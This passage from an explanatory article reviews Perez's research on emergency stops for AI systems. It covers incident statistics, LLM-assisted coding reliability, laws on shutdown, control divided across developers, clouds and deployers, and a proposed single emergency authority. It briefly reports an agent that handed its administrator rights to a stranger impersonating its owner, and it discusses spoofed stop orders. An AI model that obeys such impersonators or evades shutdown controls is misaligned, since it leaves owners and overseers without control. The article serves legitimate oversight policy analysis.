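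For AI agents, by contrast, missing technology accounted for 30 of the 35 cases in which a system lacked a stop. This supports requiring companies to build a means of stopping their agents, since an order is useless if nobody can carry it out. But only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about coding agents or systems that make payments. The data also end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

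Using language models as coders made it possible to classify every incident, but it also created errors that are hard to measure. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex worked independently. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some agreement would happen by chance, because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

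$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for the kind of stop. With 80% observed agreement, this implies that chance alone would produce about 63%. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32.

Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had set in advance and his own judgement. He also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five. He had chosen harder cases, so the overall error rate may be lower. But the check shows that two models from different companies can make the same mistake, a common-cause failure that comparing their answers would not reveal.

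The 80% figure doesn't depend much on these disagreements. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 82.6% had no stop. But a database of reported harms will miss many dangers that someone averted, so the figure doesn't show how often stops work in general.

The finding that authority was usually missing is less certain. Perez told the models to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those cases were technical gaps instead, the share due to missing authority would fall from 80% to

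$$\frac{506-249}{632} \approx 41\%.$$

Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on how he classified this kind of harm.

### Divided control

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain binding requirements for a stop. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four mostly apply to a service or a customer's right to use it. For example, a California law requires providers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

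Even the laws that can stop a system don't settle how several parties should act together. Suppose a bank uses a payments agent that a software company has built on a developer's model, with the harness on a cloud provider's servers. The agent begins to send money to the wrong accounts. Each party can stop part of the activity:

- The developer can block the model, but payments the agent has already requested may still go through.
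- The bank can revoke the agent's access to its accounts, but it can't stop the agent's work for other customers.
- The cloud provider can shut down the harness's server, but the software company's systems may automatically restart the harness elsewhere.
- The state can order any of them to act, but it can't operate their controls itself.

Suppose a complete stop requires the developer, the bank, the software company and the cloud provider to act within an hour. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$.

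The EU's AI Act mainly requires such parties to inform each other. It sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the whole system has stopped. It can also assign the duty to act to a company less able to carry it out, because a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system generally becomes the legal provider, even if the original developer still runs the model.

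In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because so many officials may make this request, each could assume that another will.

Voluntary cooperation can help, but it may fail when someone refuses. In 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker computer worm. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because the members would have left.

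### The case for one emergency authority

Perez proposes that a single public agency should be able to order companies to interrupt a particular activity, but only to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency could give these orders to cloud providers, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. All the companies involved would have agreed on a plan before they put the system into use, so nobody would have to work out during an emergency who should act first.

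This arrangement would resemble the Texas rules for power emergencies, under which the grid manager gives the orders and others carry them out. A central authority could also combine reports from several companies and check that each had acted. It might be more willing to order a stop than a developer, which would lose revenue from stopping. But it would need reliable contact with every company, and a mistake by the authority could affect all of them.

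The most serious objection is that a government could misuse this power, for instance to punish a company it disliked. The AI Kill Switch Act has limited protection against this. The Secretary would decide both whether an incident had occurred and whether to reconsider the order, and could reject an appeal by not answering it. Under Perez's proposal, the agency would have to give reasons, its orders would expire after a short period unless it provided new evidence, and companies could get a prompt review. An expiry date would be especially useful because the government would have to keep justifying a long stop, rather than the company having to fight it.

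Governments can stop AI systems without a dedicated emergency power. In June, the US government used export controls for this purpose, although they had no procedure designed for it. A specific law could restrict officials more than their existing broad powers do, but only if it also prevented them from using those powers to avoid its limits.

People outside the government might misuse the power too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A false order that appeared to come from a trusted authority could do the same to many companies at once. Companies would therefore need to verify who sent each order and whether the sender had the authority to issue it, using software that the agent could not alter.

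Another objection is that a kill switch might create a false sense of security. Pilots have the means and the duty to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. California's proposal for regular independent tests would help show whether an AI shutdown works. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the capability but doesn't expressly require them to test it before an emergency. Neither proposal would make it possible to shut down downloaded models.

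Disruption from stopping an AI system is harder to avoid. Under the federal bill, the Secretary would have to consider critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. But an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident, with no explicit duty to weigh the harm the stop itself might cause. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure is better, but it concerns the choice between measures more than their effect on a hospital or a bank. Perez would require such institutions to maintain a minimum service without the AI system, such as assessing patients or authorising payments.
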